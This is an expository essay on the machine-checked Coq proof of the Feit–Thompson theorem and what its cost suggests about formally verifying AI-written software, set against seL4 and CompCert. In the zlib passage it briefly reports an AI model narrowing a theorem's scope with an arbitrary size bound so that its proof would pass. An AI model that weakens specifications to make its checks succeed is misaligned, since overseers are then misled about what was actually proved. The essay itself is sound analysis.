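# What the machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem shows about proving large AI software safe

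## Machine-checked proof, and the argument from one theorem to software

The Feit–Thompson theorem is a result in group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry. A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube, and finite groups break down into basic factors somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that its factors all have prime size. According to Microsoft's 2012 account of the project (Knies, *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*), a team led by Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research later spent six years rewriting the proof in about 170,000 lines for Coq, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step.

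The project matters outside mathematics because programs like Coq can also check proofs about software. Such a proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody has tested. Some researchers want AI systems to meet this standard. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that a human write down what a program must do, that an AI write the program and a proof that it does this, and that a small checker examine the proof. Whether this could work for large systems depends partly on how hard such proofs are to produce. The Feit–Thompson project is one measured case of a very large proof.

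### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs, and which checks every step. Coq, Lean and Isabelle are examples. Coq's developers finished renaming it The Rocq Prover with version 9.0 in March 2025 (Rocq, 2025), though most writing about Feit–Thompson uses the old name. Formalisation means rewriting an existing human proof so that a proof assistant can check it.

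A very small case shows the mechanism. Lean FRO's *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a textbook from the nonprofit that develops Lean, includes a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. With minor changes of lettering, it begins with a definition:

`def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k`

In words, a natural number n is even if there is some number k such that n is twice k. Then comes the theorem:

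`theorem even_plus_even (h1 : IsEven m) (h2 : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n)`

The brackets hold two assumptions, with the names h1 and h2: m is even, and n is even. The claim follows the last colon.

The proof uses the definition to unpack h1 into a number w1 with m = 2 × w1, and h2 into a number w2 with n = 2 × w2. To show that m + n is even, the proof needs a number whose double is m + n, and it uses w1 + w2. It then has to show that m + n = 2 × (w1 + w2). Lean replaces m and n by what they equal, which turns the left side into 2 × w1 + 2 × w2, and then applies the distributive law, which is already proved in its library. Lean checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules and the definitions and theorems it has already accepted. If a step does not fit, the proof fails, even when the claim is true. In his talk *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the system, gives the example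 of someone who claims that 3 is odd and offers 2 as the number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. Lean rejects the proof because 2 is the wrong number, even though 3 is odd.

In longer proofs, nobody writes out every step. People use commands called tactics to find and fill in the small steps. They also rely on a library of definitions and theorems that the proof assistant has already checked. ZIB (2024), a tutorial from a Berlin research institute, proves the same fact about even numbers in six lines, then uses Lean to search Mathlib, its main mathematical library, which gives a one-line proof because somebody had already proved a slightly more general fact. This is a small example of the whole reason to expect later proofs to take less work than earlier ones.

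### What still needs trust

The proof kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks every step of a finished proof. Because of this check, bugs in tactics matter little, as do mistakes or cheating by an AI that writes proofs. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) says such a kernel is a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit completely. Programmers have also written independent kernels for Lean, so people can check one kernel's result with another.

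Machine-checked proof still requires a small amount of trust, because the kernel that checks the proofs can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows, and that they pushed a fix one hour after his report. The independent kernel nanoda did not share the bug, but Lean FRO's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that a single proof could exploit this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda together, as Kumar had demonstrated.

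A sound kernel does not ensure that a formal statement means what its author intended. If the even-number example had mistakenly defined "n is even" as "there is some k such that n = k", every number would count as even, and Lean would still accept the theorem. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Only a reader can determine the meaning, by reading the statement and every definition it relies on. The same guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones, and for high-risk cases it recommends checking them against a copy of the statement that a person wrote in a trusted environment. De Moura calls the formal statement "the trust anchor" and expects reading it to remain a human job even when AI drafts it.

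The blogger ezyang also raised this worry about Feit–Thompson in *This is really the End*, asking what would happen if Gonthier's team had proved something other than the theorem. He thought the risk was very low, because the formal proof follows the published one closely and a wrong definition would probably cause only local problems.

### A program as the subject of a theorem

A program has an exact meaning, so we can prove things about it as we do about numbers. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* says there is no sharp distinction between verifying mathematics and verifying a system, because once someone has described the system in mathematical terms, proving it correct is theorem proving.

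De Moura's example is zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. At Lean FRO, Kim Morrison had Claude, a general-purpose AI model, rewrite zlib in Lean and prove theorems about the result. Stripped of technical detail, the main one is

`decompress (compress data level) = data`

for every piece of data under one gigabyte and every compression level. The size limit has nothing to do with compression. The AI picked a bound that was large enough to make its proof go through, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

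An equation like this is a formal specification, a statement in a logical language of what a program must do or must never do. Formal verification means proving that a program, or a model of it, meets such a specification. A specification can be weak. A pair of functions that left all data unchanged would satisfy the zlib equation but compress nothing. Functional correctness is much more demanding, because it requires a program to do exactly what its specification says on every input. De Moura describes one convenient way to prove it, which is to write a slow program that is obviously right and prove that the fast one always gives the same answers.

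Many specifications are safety properties, and here the technical term is much narrower than the everyday word. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. What makes it a safety property is that any run which breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the damage. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, and P for the property. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

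σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Two of the safety properties in "Defining Liveness" are that a server handles requests in the order they arrive, and that two processes are never in a critical section at once (a stretch of code reserved for one process at a time). The requirement that a program eventually finishes is a liveness property, because the program might still finish however long it has been running. The paper proves that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

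This definition does not refer to harm to people. The "bad event" is whatever the person writing the specification can describe in terms of the program's states, and Alpern and Schneider remark that good and bad things are "not well-defined concepts". The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A program with many proved safety properties can still hurt someone if none of those properties rules out that kind of harm.

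### Two conclusions from the same six years

Coq's developers have long treated it as a tool for both mathematics and software. OCaml's *coq-coreversion Documentation* lists the Feit–Thompson theorem among Coq's typical applications, alongside CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). This raises the question of what the theorem implies about software, which has two opposite answers.

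The pessimistic version of the argument is that machine-checked proofs about large programs are out of reach. A team of specialists needed six years to write a proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem that the checker accepted, even though mathematicians had already published and accepted a proof. Large programs contain far more detail than 255 pages of mathematics, and nobody has written out their proofs in advance.

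Knies's account treats this argument as an objection to be answered. Andrew Blake, who directed Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory, granted that six years "might seem a long time for one theorem" but explained why it was not. Others have made the underlying claim about cost, including some who favour verification. Gonthier wrote in 2008 that the main technical difficulty with program proofs was that formal proofs are very hard to produce. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article from Galois, a company that works on verification, describes the cost as quickly becoming prohibitive.

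On the optimistic view, most of the six years went into things that last. Blake replied that the team had coded and verified textbooks' worth of standard group theory along the way, and had strengthened Coq itself, which other people were using to verify security-critical code. Gonthier similarly said that he wanted to learn how to build mathematical theories inside a computer and make them fit together, and that he chose a theorem that seemed out of reach to test whether he had succeeded. Ezyang concluded that proving theorems in Coq "does scale", at least to a proof of this size, and that the project left behind a large toolbox. On this view, the next proof should take less work, whether it is about a group or a program. The explicit step to software comes mostly from Knies, who reported a hope that the work could lead to "similarly big results in proofs of programs". Gonthier's remarks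 in the article about what he had learned concern mathematics.

De Moura himself argues from a theorem to software, using a theorem other than Feit–Thompson as his precedent. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged users of Lean to check a difficult proof of his that he still had small doubts about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it with only minor corrections, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In *Why Lean?* (April 2026), de Moura promised that Signal Shot would be "the Liquid Tensor Experiment of Software Verification". Lean FRO (2026) describes Signal Shot as a joint effort to verify the Signal messaging protocol and the program that implements it.

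De Moura's slides hardly argue for the analogy, but his essay on zlib does. He writes that "verifying software is mathematics" because the reasoning is the same, so a large library of formal mathematics serves engineers too, and anyone who builds on a verified component can rely on its proofs. He adds that the obstacle was always the labor of writing proofs by hand and that AI is removing it, which Blake could not have said in 2012. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and was speaking at a pre-launch event for the project, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. He concedes that zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system, and that there is a real gap between it and a fully verified set of software.

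Pessimists and optimists thus disagree about how the effort required for proof will change. Both take the effort required in mathematics and apply it to programs to forecast whether people will be able to prove large software safe. That forecast depends on five premises.

1. The effort is known. "Six years" has to be a fair measure of something, and it matters how much of that time went into the theorem itself and how much into libraries and tools that later projects get for free.

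2. Software effort behaves like mathematical effort. Ezyang suggests a possible difference: proofs about ordinary software tend to be "superficial but large", because of the number of incidental details, while the Feit–Thompson proof is long and deep.

3. Effort is what limits us. If AI can supply proofs in whatever quantity people want, the pessimist's six years lose their force, and so do the savings that the optimist expects from reuse.

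4. Somebody can state the property. The Feit–Thompson theorem fits in one sentence, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant decades before Gonthier began. Cheap proofs are of no use for a requirement that nobody can write down, and expensive ones are not the reason it remains unproved.

5. The proof holds of the system that runs. A theorem about groups has no running system to match. The zlib theorem is about functions in Lean that an AI wrote to behave like the original, whereas the library in everyday use is a separate program in the language C.

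## What it took to check the Feit–Thompson theorem in Coq

Both arguments rely on the six years that Gonthier's team spent on the proof, so it matters what the work involved. The theorem, that every finite group of odd order is solvable, takes one sentence to state, but the proof the team followed fills two books. Those books assume a graduate education in algebra, much of which nobody had yet written out for Coq.

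### The theorem, on a group of 21 elements

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements of the set to give an element of the set. The operation is associative, meaning (ab)c = a(bc). Combining the identity element with any element leaves that element unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The order of a finite group is the number of its elements.

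For example, take the whole numbers from 0 to 6 and let arithmetic wrap around at 7, so that 5 + 4 = 2. Consider the maps x ↦ ax + b, where a is 1, 2 or 4 and b is any of the seven numbers. Applying one of these maps and then another gives a map of the same kind, because the product of any two of 1, 2 and 4 is again 1, 2 or 4 (2 × 4 = 8, which wraps around to 1). The maps therefore form a group of order 3 × 7 = 21. This group is not abelian, which means that it can matter which of two maps comes first. Adding 1 and then doubling turns x into 2x + 2, while doubling and then adding 1 turns it into 2x + 1.

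Seven of the maps have a = 1 and simply shift every number by b. These shifts form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. The subgroup is normal, which means that applying any map in the group, then a shift, then the inverse of the first map always gives another shift. For example, if we double, add 1, and then undo the doubling, which here means multiplying by 4, x becomes 4(2x + 1) = x + 4. If we treat elements that differ only by a member of a normal subgroup as the same, the result is still a group, called the quotient. Ignoring shifts leaves only the value of a, so this quotient has three elements.

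A group is solvable if a chain of subgroups leads from the identity alone to the whole group, where each subgroup is normal in the next and each successive quotient is abelian. For finite groups, this is equivalent to having a chain whose quotients all have prime order. Our group has such a chain, which goes from the identity to the seven shifts to all 21 maps, with quotients of order 7 and 3. Some groups of even order are not solvable. For example, the 60 rotations of an icosahedron form a non-abelian group whose only normal subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so no such chain exists. Feit and Thompson proved that every finite group of odd order is solvable.

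### How the proof goes

Gonthier's team worked mostly from two books that simplified the argument of the 1963 paper, one by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman and the other by Thomas Peterfalvi. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, 2013) outlines the proof. Suppose the theorem is false, and let G be a smallest counterexample. The order of a subgroup divides the order of the group, so every subgroup of G has odd order, and every subgroup smaller than G is solvable. G has no normal subgroup except itself and the identity. If it had another, both that subgroup and the quotient would be solvable, and joining their chains would make G solvable.

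The first half of the proof, local analysis, uses these few facts to work out what the largest proper subgroups of G look like. It takes one prime at a time. If pᵏ is the highest power of a prime p that divides the order of a group, the group has a subgroup of order pᵏ. The proof reconstructs the large subgroups of G from pieces like this. Most of these large subgroups turn out to be close to Frobenius groups. The group of order 21 is a small Frobenius group. Each of its 14 maps that are not shifts leaves exactly one of the seven numbers in place. The group therefore consists of the shifts and seven subgroups of order 3, one for each number, which share only the identity. After many exceptions and detours, local analysis leaves five possible cases for the structure of G.

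Character theory then removes four of them. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches the group operation. Its character records the trace of each matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Characters behave like vectors. The basic ones, called irreducible characters, have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and every other character is a whole-number combination of them. Squared lengths are therefore whole numbers, which severely limits the ways G could exist.

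One step in Peterfalvi's book shows how tight the constraints are. It starts with a grid of integer combinations of irreducible characters, each with squared length 3. Since 3 is a sum of nonzero squares only as 1 + 1 + 1, each entry must be a sum or difference of exactly three irreducible characters. Two different entries have inner product 1 if they share a row or column, and 0 otherwise. Two pages of casework then prove that if the grid has at least four rows and two columns, all the entries in a column share an irreducible character with the same sign.

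*Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales 2014) explains the last case. Some of the largest subgroups consist of maps much like x ↦ ax + b above, but on a finite field with p^q elements, where p and q are primes, and with an extra symmetry of the field included. Galois theory, which studies such symmetries, gives a polynomial of degree q that has the p numbers 0, 1, …, p − 1 as roots. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, so p ≤ q. The same argument with p and q exchanged gives q ≤ p. Then p = q, which contradicts an earlier result from local analysis, so G cannot exist.

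Gonthier and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way the proof combines theories. The proof may treat an object as a group in one line and as a vector space over a finite field in the next, and a formal version has to allow both without lengthy conversions. No part of the proof depends on a long computation, unlike the proof of the four-colour theorem that Gonthier had checked earlier.

### Making textbook algebra checkable

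Mathematicians leave out most of what a proof checker needs. *Machine-checked mathematics* (Mahboubi 2016) gives the textbook formula for the determinant of a matrix as an example. Readers know without thinking which addition and multiplication its sum and product signs refer to, and that the index runs from 1 to the size of the matrix. A computer must be given all of this, but nobody could read or write proofs that spelled it out. Mahboubi was on the team that checked the Feit–Thompson theorem. The team wrote its proofs in SSReflect, an extension of Coq's proof language, and collected its results in a library called Mathematical Components.

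SSReflect is short for "small scale reflection", the team's most basic technique. Coq's logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so a proof cannot simply split into the cases x = y and x ≠ y. But for finite objects, a short program can settle such questions. In boolean reflection, the proof writer states a property both as a logical statement and as a program that returns true or false, and proves once that the two agree.

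Evenness is a simple case. The logical statement is the definition in the Lean example, that n = 2k for some k. The program divides n by 2 and checks whether the remainder is 0. Once someone has proved that the program returns true exactly when such a k exists, later proofs can use whichever form is easier. They can run the program to show that 22 is even, or use the fact that it returned true for some n to obtain k. They can also split into cases, because the program returns only true or false.

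The technique also solves a problem with subsets. In Coq, an element of a subset is a pair: the element and a proof that it belongs. Two pairs are equal only if both their elements and their proofs are equal, but mathematicians don't want to keep track of the proofs. When a program decides membership by returning true or false, a known theorem guarantees that any two proofs that an element belongs are equal, so two pairs are equal whenever their elements are.

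Another decision was not to give each group its own type, though that would have been natural. In Coq, every object has a type, a label that determines what one can do with it. If each group had its own type, the shift x ↦ x + 1 would be one object as a member of the group of 21 maps and a different object as a member of the subgroup of shifts. Gonthier (2023) writes in *Foothills and cathedrals*, "Group theory is really subgroup theory." The Feit–Thompson proof moves between subgroups all the time, so it would have to convert between such objects constantly.

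The team therefore created a type only for one large ambient group and treated the other groups as subsets of it. A subset counts as a group if it contains the identity and the product of any two of its members. The definition can leave out inverses because, in a finite group, the powers of any element come back to the identity, and the power just before that is the inverse. Working inside one group loses little generality, since any two unrelated groups fit inside a larger one made of pairs of their elements. A quotient still needs a new type because it has a new operation. Hales counts these ambient groups among the biggest differences in style between the Coq proof and the original.

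Many constructions in group theory make sense only under certain conditions, but a function in Coq must return a value for every input of the right type. For example, the quotient G/H requires H to be normal in G. In the group of order 21, the three maps x, 2x and 4x form a subgroup H that is not normal, so G/H is undefined in a textbook. Gonthier's definition first restricts G to the elements g for which gH = Hg. Only the elements of H meet this condition, so G/H is H/H, a group with one element.

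That answer isn't useful in itself, but it lets people write G/H without first proving that H is normal in G. However, the usual rule that G/H has as many elements as the order of G divided by the order of H would give 21 ÷ 3 = 7 here, and the true count is 1. The formal version of the rule must therefore require H to be normal in G, and people have to check this whenever they use the rule. Gonthier and colleagues acknowledge this as the downside of the approach.

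Much of this checking is routine, and the team had Coq do it. Suppose G and H are groups, f is a map that respects the group operation, and a proof needs the fact that f(G ∩ H) contains the identity. The library has a lemma that every group contains the identity, but first Coq has to recognise f(G ∩ H) as a group. A proof on paper would usually leave this step out. The team registered rules, known as canonical structures, with Coq's type inference, the procedure that works out what kind of object an expression stands for. One rule is that the intersection of two groups is a group, and another is that the image of a group under such a map is a group. The user writes only the name of the lemma, and Coq works backwards through the rules. The image is a group if G ∩ H is, and G ∩ H is a group because G and H are.

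Canonical structures also allow the Coq formula for the determinant to be about as short as the one a mathematician would type for a journal, but Gonthier and colleagues call programming the mechanism "quite tricky". Type inference deals with types, not with values such as the intersection of two particular sets, so the team had to encode values as parts of types so that inference could handle them.

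Some of the work went into supporting common patterns of argument. When two numbers a and b play the same role in a statement, mathematicians assume "without loss of generality" that a ≤ b. SSReflect has a command for this. The user proves the statement under the extra assumption, then gives a separate and usually very short proof that the general case follows. The character theory also uses chains of inequalities that end where they began, as in u ≤ v ≤ w ≤ u. All the terms must then be equal, and the conclusion comes from the conditions under which each step is an equality. The library therefore stores an inequality such as 2mn ≤ m² + n² together with its condition for equality, m = n.

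Automatic proof search, by contrast, helped very little. The notable exception was the two pages of casework on Peterfalvi's grid, which the team first checked by hand. Later Pascal Fontaine, a developer of an automatic solver, restated the problem in a form such a solver could handle, and the team eventually wrote its own search procedure inside Coq. The new version was shorter than the handwritten one and compiled in half the time.

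### Lines, definitions and theorems

Gonthier and colleagues report that the proof took more than 150,000 lines of proof scripts, with roughly 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. About 40,000 of those lines correspond to the roughly 250 pages of the two main books. They put the expansion factor, the number of lines of formal proof per line of text, at four to five.

The factor of 4 or 5 for Feit–Thompson is lower than many people would guess. In January 2018 the philosopher Neil Tennant suggested on a mailing list that formal proofs are longer than informal ones by two or three orders of magnitude. A reply in the thread *blow-up factor* cited the Feit–Thompson factor and pointed out that such figures depend on what one counts. The Feit–Thompson factor leaves out the library. If the 40,000 lines outside the library are four to five times the length of the books, the books have 8,000 to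 10,000 lines, and the whole development is 15 to 19 times as long as they are. But this larger ratio is too high, because the library also covers material from other textbooks, which the comparison doesn't count.

Gonthier and colleagues report that the library accounts for almost 80 percent of the total length. Germoni (2013), a mathematician from Lyon, gives 70 percent in the talk *Des erreurs, des preuves, des caractères et un Coq*. The difference probably comes from rounding and from where each source draws the line between library and proof. In the abstract of a later talk, Gonthier (2017) says the library made possible a formal proof "comparable in size and abstraction level" to the textbook one.

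The first public figures were different. A few hours after the team finished, team member Laurent Théry sent round an email, which Knies reproduces, listing 170,000 lines, 15,000 definitions and 4,300 theorems. The last two labels are almost certainly swapped, because the numbers would then be close to the published paper's 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems, and it would be strange for a mathematical library to have more than three definitions for every theorem. Nobody seems to have explained the remaining differences, but they don't affect the overall picture. "More than 150,000" lines is compatible with 170,000, and the team may also have counted different files or tidied up before publication.

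### Years and people

The project began in May 2006, according to LRI's *DIGITEO seminar, June 20 2013* (2013), an announcement from a French computer science laboratory that calls the effort "almost fulltime work". It ended on 20 September 2012. Neither Gonthier and colleagues nor Knies gives the effort in person-years, which a comparison with software would need.

The paper has 15 authors and the project took six years, so the authors spent at most 90 person-years on it. The total would be that high only if all 15 worked on nothing else from the first month to the last, and an author list is no evidence that they did. Mahboubi remarks in *Entretien avec Assia Mahboubi* that she was lucky to be there at the very start, which suggests that others were not. Germoni's slides give "6 years for 5–10 people", which would be 30 to 60 person-years if those people worked full time. He was not on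 the team and does not say where he got the number, so we treat it as a rough guess by a well-informed outsider.

Two other large formalisations help put this in context. Flyspeck, led by Hales, checked his proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges. The Liquid Tensor Experiment checked the theorem that Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an account of a recent AI-assisted formalisation, collects the figures that each project reported. In the table below, only the headcount for Feit–Thompson comes from Germoni.

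| Project | Proof assistant | Lines | Calendar time | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson | Coq | about 150,000 | 6 years | 5–10 people (Germoni's figure) |
| Flyspeck | HOL Light and Isabelle | about 500,000 | 11 years | about 20 work-years |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Lean | about 90,000 | about 18 months | about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists |

Nie and colleagues warn that line counts are not comparable between proof assistants. Calendar time is not a much better measure of work. Flyspeck took 11 years, almost twice as long as Feit–Thompson, but its 20 work-years average out to fewer than two people at a time. If Germoni is even roughly right, Feit–Thompson used more labour than Flyspeck in about half the time. The pessimistic argument uses "six years" as a quantity of work, but measuring work in calendar time can put these projects in the wrong order.

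Formalisation may now take less labour, but the 18 months of the Liquid Tensor Experiment are not strong evidence of it. A dozen people working full time for 18 months would put in 18 person-years, close to the figure for Flyspeck, and we do not know what fraction of their time the participants gave. The theorems also differ in length and subject. Most importantly, the participants could build on Mathlib, which Lean's users had been writing since 2017. The 18 months exclude the labour that went into Mathlib, whereas Gonthier's six years include the time his team spent writing its own library.

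### Two years for the proof, four for the library

In his 2023 slides, Gonthier puts the proof at 45,000 lines and "2 years (+ 4 for the library)". This agrees with the 2013 paper, where he and his colleagues say that getting the base and intermediate libraries right took the most time. Hales also writes that most of the work went into the algebra libraries and related computer infrastructure. He thanks Mahboubi for answering many questions, so his account is not fully independent, but we see no reason to doubt the claim.

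"Getting the libraries right" involved a lot of rebuilding. After each batch of new material, the team went back to consolidate what it had. For example, it first built the complex algebraic numbers, which the character theory needs, on top of a separate construction of the real algebraic numbers, then reworked the construction so that it no longer needed the real ones. Gonthier's slides show a similar change to characters. In an early version, the assumption that a function on a group behaved like a character was separate from the function, and theorem after theorem had to repeat it. The team then built the assumption into the type. A project that inherits the finished library does not have to repeat these false starts.

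The choice of theorem also made the library large. Nobody seriously doubted the proof. In her interview, Mahboubi recalls that some mathematicians had dismissed the four-colour work as not real mathematics, and that Gonthier wanted an example that would impress them. Her 2016 article adds that Feit–Thompson was attractive as a case study because its prerequisites cover a broad range of algebra. Someone who only wanted to check a long proof with as little work as possible would have chosen one with fewer prerequisites.

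Six years is a poor estimate of how long a proof of this length takes once a suitable library exists. Two years is a better estimate, but another team would need longer. The people who did it in two years had written the library themselves, with this proof in mind, and knew how to program Coq's type inference, and few others were so well prepared. Mahboubi says in the interview that proof assistants were probably not yet ready for non-experts, and in 2016 she wrote that the lack of libraries had long kept outsiders from even considering a project on their own research, with Hales as the notable exception. The team also started from a text that specialists had spent decades simplifying, and had to correct or rephrase only a few of its arguments. Even with these advantages, the proof took two years for 250 pages, not counting the work on the library. That is a long time, and it should temper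 optimism that reuse makes later proofs quick.

It is less clear how much of this work could help with software. The library is mostly about groups, fields, matrices and characters, and few programs need theorems about those. Gonthier and colleagues write that software verification commonly relies on splitting into cases and on induction over the structure of data, while the Feit–Thompson proof uses many other patterns of argument that needed new support. According to Germoni, one reason Gonthier chose a hard theorem in algebra was that its difficulties differ from those of certifying software.

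The methods seem more likely to carry over to software than the theorems, but here the influence ran largely from programming to mathematics. Type inference comes from programming languages, and Gonthier and colleagues describe the transfer of "generic programming" to formal proofs as a crucial ingredient of their success. Generic programming means writing code once so that it works for many kinds of data. Gonthier had worked on programming languages and on the flight software of the Ariane 5 rocket before he turned to group theory.

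## What verified software cost when people wrote the proofs

Gonthier's project can help us estimate the work needed to verify software only if proofs about programs take similar effort. The natural comparison is with two programs that people verified before AI could write long proofs. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. (It is unrelated to the proof kernel of a proof assistant.) CompCert is the verified compiler that appears next to the Feit–Thompson theorem in Coq's list of applications. Both teams proved functional correctness by refinement.

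### How a refinement proof works

A refinement proof takes two descriptions of one system and shows that the more detailed one does only what the other allows. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) used three descriptions of an operating-system kernel. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. The executable specification fixes the algorithms and data structures, and a compiler turns the C code into the running kernel.

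One example is the scheduler, which decides what the processor works on next. In the abstract specification, it may choose any ready task or stay idle. In the executable specification, it searches queues of tasks from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready task. The C code does this with arrays and pointers. The refinement is correct because the abstract specification permits whichever task the search finds. The refinement would fail if the scheduler picked a task still waiting for a message.

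The proof goes one step at a time. It starts from a relation R, which holds when a detailed state s and an abstract state σ describe the same situation. For every step that the detailed system can take from s to a new state s′, the team has to prove:

R(s, σ) and s → s′ ⇒ there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(s′, σ′)

For each step the concrete system takes, the abstract system can take a matching step. If the two systems also start in matching states, they match throughout every run. One such proof links the C code to the executable specification, and another links the executable specification to the abstract specification. Together they show that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

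A queue that holds at most four numbers is a small example. Its specification treats the queue as a list, where "enqueue" adds a number at the end and "dequeue" removes and returns the first number. Programmers often implement such a queue as a ring buffer. This is an array with four cells, a[0] to a[3], plus the index h of the cell with the oldest entry and the number of entries n. The entries occupy consecutive cells starting at a[h], continuing from a[3] to a[0].

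`enqueue(x): if n = 4, refuse; else a[(h + n) mod 4] := x; n := n + 1`

`dequeue(): if n = 0, refuse; else r := a[h]; h := (h + 1) mod 4; n := n − 1; return r`

The relation R holds when reading n cells from h onwards gives the list. Suppose h = 3 and n = 2, with 5 in cell 3 and 8 in cell 0, so the list is 5, 8. Enqueueing 9 writes it to cell (3 + 2) mod 4 = 1. Reading from cell 3 now gives 5, 8, 9, as the specification requires.

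The general proof also has to show that a new number never overwrites one still in the queue. This requires an invariant, a fact that holds before and after every operation. Here, it is that h is between 0 and 3 and n is between 0 and 4. The code refuses a new number only when n is exactly 4, so if n ever reached 5, enqueue would overwrite the second-oldest entry. The invariant rules out 5, so whenever the code accepts a number, n is less than 4 and the next cell is free.

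Checking that enqueue and dequeue preserve this invariant takes a few lines. But in an operating system kernel, other code can write to the same memory, so the proof also has to show that this code never changes h, n or the array by accident. Klein and colleagues give the scheduler's queues as an example, because a stray pointer operation anywhere in the kernel could damage them. The team proved more than 150 invariants, most of which depend on one another.

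### Twenty person-years for seL4

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The two refinement steps account for 165,000 of them, and the rest consists of frameworks, libraries and proofs that tools generated.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into work that other projects could use, such as proof tools, libraries and a formal account of what C programs mean. The other 11 went into seL4 itself, with eight spent on the step from the abstract to the executable specification and a little under three on the step from there to C. Invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the first step, or more than half of all the proof work specific to seL4.

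People misquote these figures much as they misquote the six years for Feit–Thompson. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that other researchers keep citing 20 person-years and 200,000 lines as what it took to verify the kernel, when the right numbers are 11 and 165,000. The smaller figures are fairer only if the next team can use the frameworks. In 2009 the seL4 team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, which would be a large saving but is only an estimate. Heiser wrote in 2025 that he did not expect anyone to verify something truly like seL4 at much lower cost soon, though he had in mind proofs by people and by the automatic solvers of the time.

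Better evidence for reuse comes from later work on seL4. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report how much work it took to add security proofs after proving functional correctness. One of these properties was integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission. The team proved integrity for the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the C code, and refinement then guaranteed it for the code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, and the team estimates that proving it directly for the C code would have taken about ten times the effort.

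Confidentiality was harder to prove. When a specification leaves a choice open, an implementation can make that choice depend on a secret and still be a correct refinement. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months spent on confidentiality.

Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines would be too expensive for most software, but at this size proof was affordable where failure is very expensive. The 2014 paper puts the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code. The industry rule of thumb for a high grade of security certification, which gives less assurance, is $1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper gave that rule of thumb as $10,000, which its successor calls "an embarrassing typo".) *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) estimates that verification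 costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering of embedded systems. The pessimist's case therefore has to rest on how the cost changes as programs grow.

### CompCert, and why proof-to-code ratios mislead

A compiler needs a different sort of specification, because its output is another program. CompCert's correctness proof shows that the machine code the compiler produces behaves as the source program allows. To state this, its developers had to define formally what programs mean in the source language, the machine language and the intermediate languages between them.

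CompCert's original development contained 42,000 lines of Coq, according to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London. About 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages and 32,000 are proof. He gives no figure for the labour, so CompCert is useful here mainly as a check on size. By version 1.9.1 it had grown to 101,608 lines and 3,723 lemmas, according to Bourke, Daum and colleagues in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*.

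CompCert thus has about five lines of proof for each line of program, and seL4 has about 19. This fourfold difference doesn't show that kernels are four times as hard to verify as compilers, partly because CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, which is much easier to reason about than C.

Heiser's more basic objection is that a low ratio of proof to code may mean either that the proof was efficient or that it proved very little. He illustrates this with a function that sorts a list. Suppose someone proves only that the output has the right length and is in increasing order. A function that returned 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever numbers it was given, would pass. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules this out, but a function that turned 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. A full specification must also say that each number occurs equally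 often in both lists. Each stronger specification needs a longer proof of the same code.

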